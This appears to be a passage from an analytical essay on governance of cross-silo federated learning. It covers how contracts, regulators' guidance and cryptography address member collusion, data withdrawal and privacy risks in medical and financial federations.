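Existing networks deal with ownership by asking members for roughly equal contributions and giving all of them the final model. Intellectual property is a major concern where a company's data gives it a competitive advantage. Members with little data also tend to gain the most, which was Buchanan's complaint about MELLODDY. Federations therefore tend to form between organisations of similar size.

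This solution weakens confidentiality, because any member that receives the exact model can subtract its own contribution or try an attack like SRATTA. Companies of similar size in the same industry are also likely to be rivals. One researcher suggested that two small competitors might join forces against a larger one. With only two members, the exact average would reveal each member's update to the other.

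Several interviewees wanted members to be able to leave and take their contribution with them. If each member trains alone and the coordinator merges the results once, the coordinator can later subtract a departing member's parameters from the merged model. But anyone who has the model from before and after the withdrawal can compare the two and work out what was removed. Withdrawing therefore exposes a member's parameters to the other members unless they see at most one of the two versions.

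### Where research misses practice

Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers concentrate on technical problems such as reducing communication and coping with differences between datasets. Few interviewees mentioned communication as a major difficulty. Interviewees talked more about awareness and the role of platforms, and consistently named legal privacy requirements as a major obstacle. The study found little research on those requirements. Kuo and colleagues attributed the gap between the papers and the interviews to the variety of applications, a lack of investment and a habit of treating organisations like the phones in cross-device federated learning.

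The study's list of open problems includes federated learning between parties that don't trust each other, with cryptography as the proposed solution. The projects it covered had avoided that problem by choosing partners they already knew. This creates a selection effect, because companies that distrusted each other would mostly not have joined a federation and so would not have been interviewed. The study shows how existing federations manage without much cryptography, but not whether their trust is justified or how many more federations cryptography would make possible.

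### What the paperwork does

Accounts of individual projects also put agreements first. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes three years of building a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. The members spent months on a common model and a code of conduct because they needed a formal way to manage risk and liability. Technical guarantees alone had not created trust between the institutions. Who owns a jointly trained model remained unresolved.

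Stronger cryptography doesn't remove the need for such agreements. Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation*, describe how hospitals in Munich and Rome, with 24 cancer patients each, computed joint statistics without showing each other the records. Individual calculations generally took less than a second, but getting from the proposal to the first calculation took 14 months and 98 pages of data protection documents. The researchers note that ordinary data sharing would have required most of the same steps.

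A law firm advised the Munich and Rome hospitals to treat the method as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation, which keeps the data under data protection law. In *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues (2021) had argued that multiparty homomorphic encryption makes the data anonymous, so hospitals could replace many custom contracts with standard ones. Their team included two of POSEIDON's developers. The hospitals followed the law firm's more cautious advice, and their consent form told patients that the partners would share their data in encrypted form.

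According to the review *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, attackers inside or outside a consortium might be able to identify people from model updates, so agreements often permit members to share private information in case the updates contain some. This protects members from liability to each other, but gives a curious member less reason not to search the updates for private information. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, suggest agreeing in advance whether members may do research aimed at identifying individuals, and which obligations continue after a member leaves.

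### Does a contract make an organisation passive?

The usual argument for assuming passive adversaries is that the members know each other's identities, have signed contracts and would suffer legally and commercially if they cheated. This is a good reason to expect organisations to run the agreed software. An organisation that sent false updates would risk exposure and spoil a model it wanted to use. Audits like MELLODDY's can also check the code.

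Designers often use the same argument to rule out collusion, and there it is much weaker, because colluders don't have to break the protocol.

| Event | Trace in the training | Effect of a contract |
|---|---|---|
| A member sends false updates | possibly a worse model | deters it, if the others can find the cause |
| Two members compare what they received | none | deters it only if someone finds out by other means |
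| A member studies the global model alone | none | the same, and only if the contract forbids it |
| An intruder copies two members' keys and messages | none | doesn't deter the intruder |

A penalty deters a company only if the company has a reasonable chance of having to pay it. Suppose a rival's secrets were worth €1 million to a company, and being caught taking them would cost it €20 million. If the company cared only about money, it would be deterred only if the chance of being caught were above 5%. If taking the secrets left no trace in the protocol, the company would be caught only through something like an employee talking or a patent application that seems to draw on the rival's secrets.

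Large conspiracies are harder to keep secret. If each colluding organisation had an independent 10% chance of exposing the scheme, the overall chance of exposure would be 19% with two colluders and 61% with nine. Contracts therefore work better alongside a protocol that forces an attacker to recruit many accomplices, and are least useful when the coordinator needs only one.

The motive to collude also varies. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which covers both banks and hospitals, notes that banks have competitive and regulatory reasons to keep their transactions from each other. It assumes that attackers may control a meaningful fraction of the participants. Hospitals studying a rare disease have less to gain from each other's records. A finance worker interviewed by Kuo and colleagues expected interests to align better in projects for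 the public good than in commercial ones.

Even if every member is honest, an intruder who copies the keys and messages of two hospitals knows as much as the two would if they colluded. A merger can legally have the same effect, because the new company owns both sets of stored messages unless the contract required the members to delete them. A contract can oblige members to report a breach so that the federation can change its keys, but it can't recover what the intruder has already copied.

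Kuo and colleagues report no case of members pooling their observations, but this is only partly reassuring because the other members could not notice pooling.

### What regulators say

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) with Spain's data protection agency, AEPD. The two agencies welcome keeping raw data where it is, but warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. They call reconstruction of training data complicated and expect it to work for only a fraction of the records, depending on the system. Organisations should therefore assess the risk case by case before they start, and examine the local models they exchange as well as the final one.

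The two agencies warn that an attack on the weakest participant can endanger the whole federation. They list four kinds of added safeguard:

- encryption of the data stored by each participant
- secure aggregation or other computation on protected updates
- secure hardware
- differential privacy.

The paper adds that none of these is a "silver bullet" and recommends ordinary security measures too. It doesn't discuss collusion, so an organisation that follows the advice could choose BatchCrypt or MELLODDY's masks without learning that BatchCrypt fails if the aggregator colludes with one data holder. The paper also states that it isn't an official policy position of the EDPS.

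NIST published its *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Blog Series* (2023–2025) jointly with the UK government. In a post on protecting trained models, NIST explains that participants can each add part of the noise needed to protect the global model, if everyone adds it correctly. Colluders can add their part correctly and still subtract it afterwards.

Whether updates count as personal data under EU law is still partly unsettled. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, discusses a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a holder who cannot get the additional information needed to identify people. Jacquemin advises caution, citing legal reviewers who think that local updates will often remain personal data and that the status of the combined model is less certain.

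Under the court's reasoning, collusion might also matter legally. An aggregator that could get the decryption key from any one of ten partners is arguably closer to identifying patients than one that would need all ten. This is an inference from the ruling, and a court might disagree.

*A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems* is less cautious than the regulators. It describes STRONG-AYA, a network for data on adolescents and young adults with cancer, and argues that malicious insiders or outsiders couldn't re-identify the data even if they decrypted the network's traffic, because patient records never leave their source. SRATTA shows that this claim doesn't hold for federated learning in general, though it may be closer to the truth for analyses that exchange only a few summary statistics about large groups.

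### No organisation's reasons for a number

None of these accounts describes an organisation choosing a numerical collusion threshold, and no such account was found elsewhere. TRUMPET's option of assuming that 80% of the parties are honest comes closest, but it has no published justification.

*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that allows federated averaging but not the exchange of gradients after every step, and requires at least one other data provider to take part. This requirement sets a minimum number of participants, not a collusion threshold, and a federation of two is too small to protect either member's update.

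Scheibner and colleagues favour requiring every site to help with decryption, because then no single site can open the data and each keeps control over its use. This is their argument for a technology, and they don't present it as a hospital's decision about how many partners might collude.

The lack of examples may partly reflect what researchers ask and publish. In the systematic review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, only 16 of 38 studies discussed governance. Kuo and colleagues' published questions cover how members establish trust and how much depends on contracts, but not how many members might collude. Some organisations may have settled on a number in unpublished contracts or security reviews.
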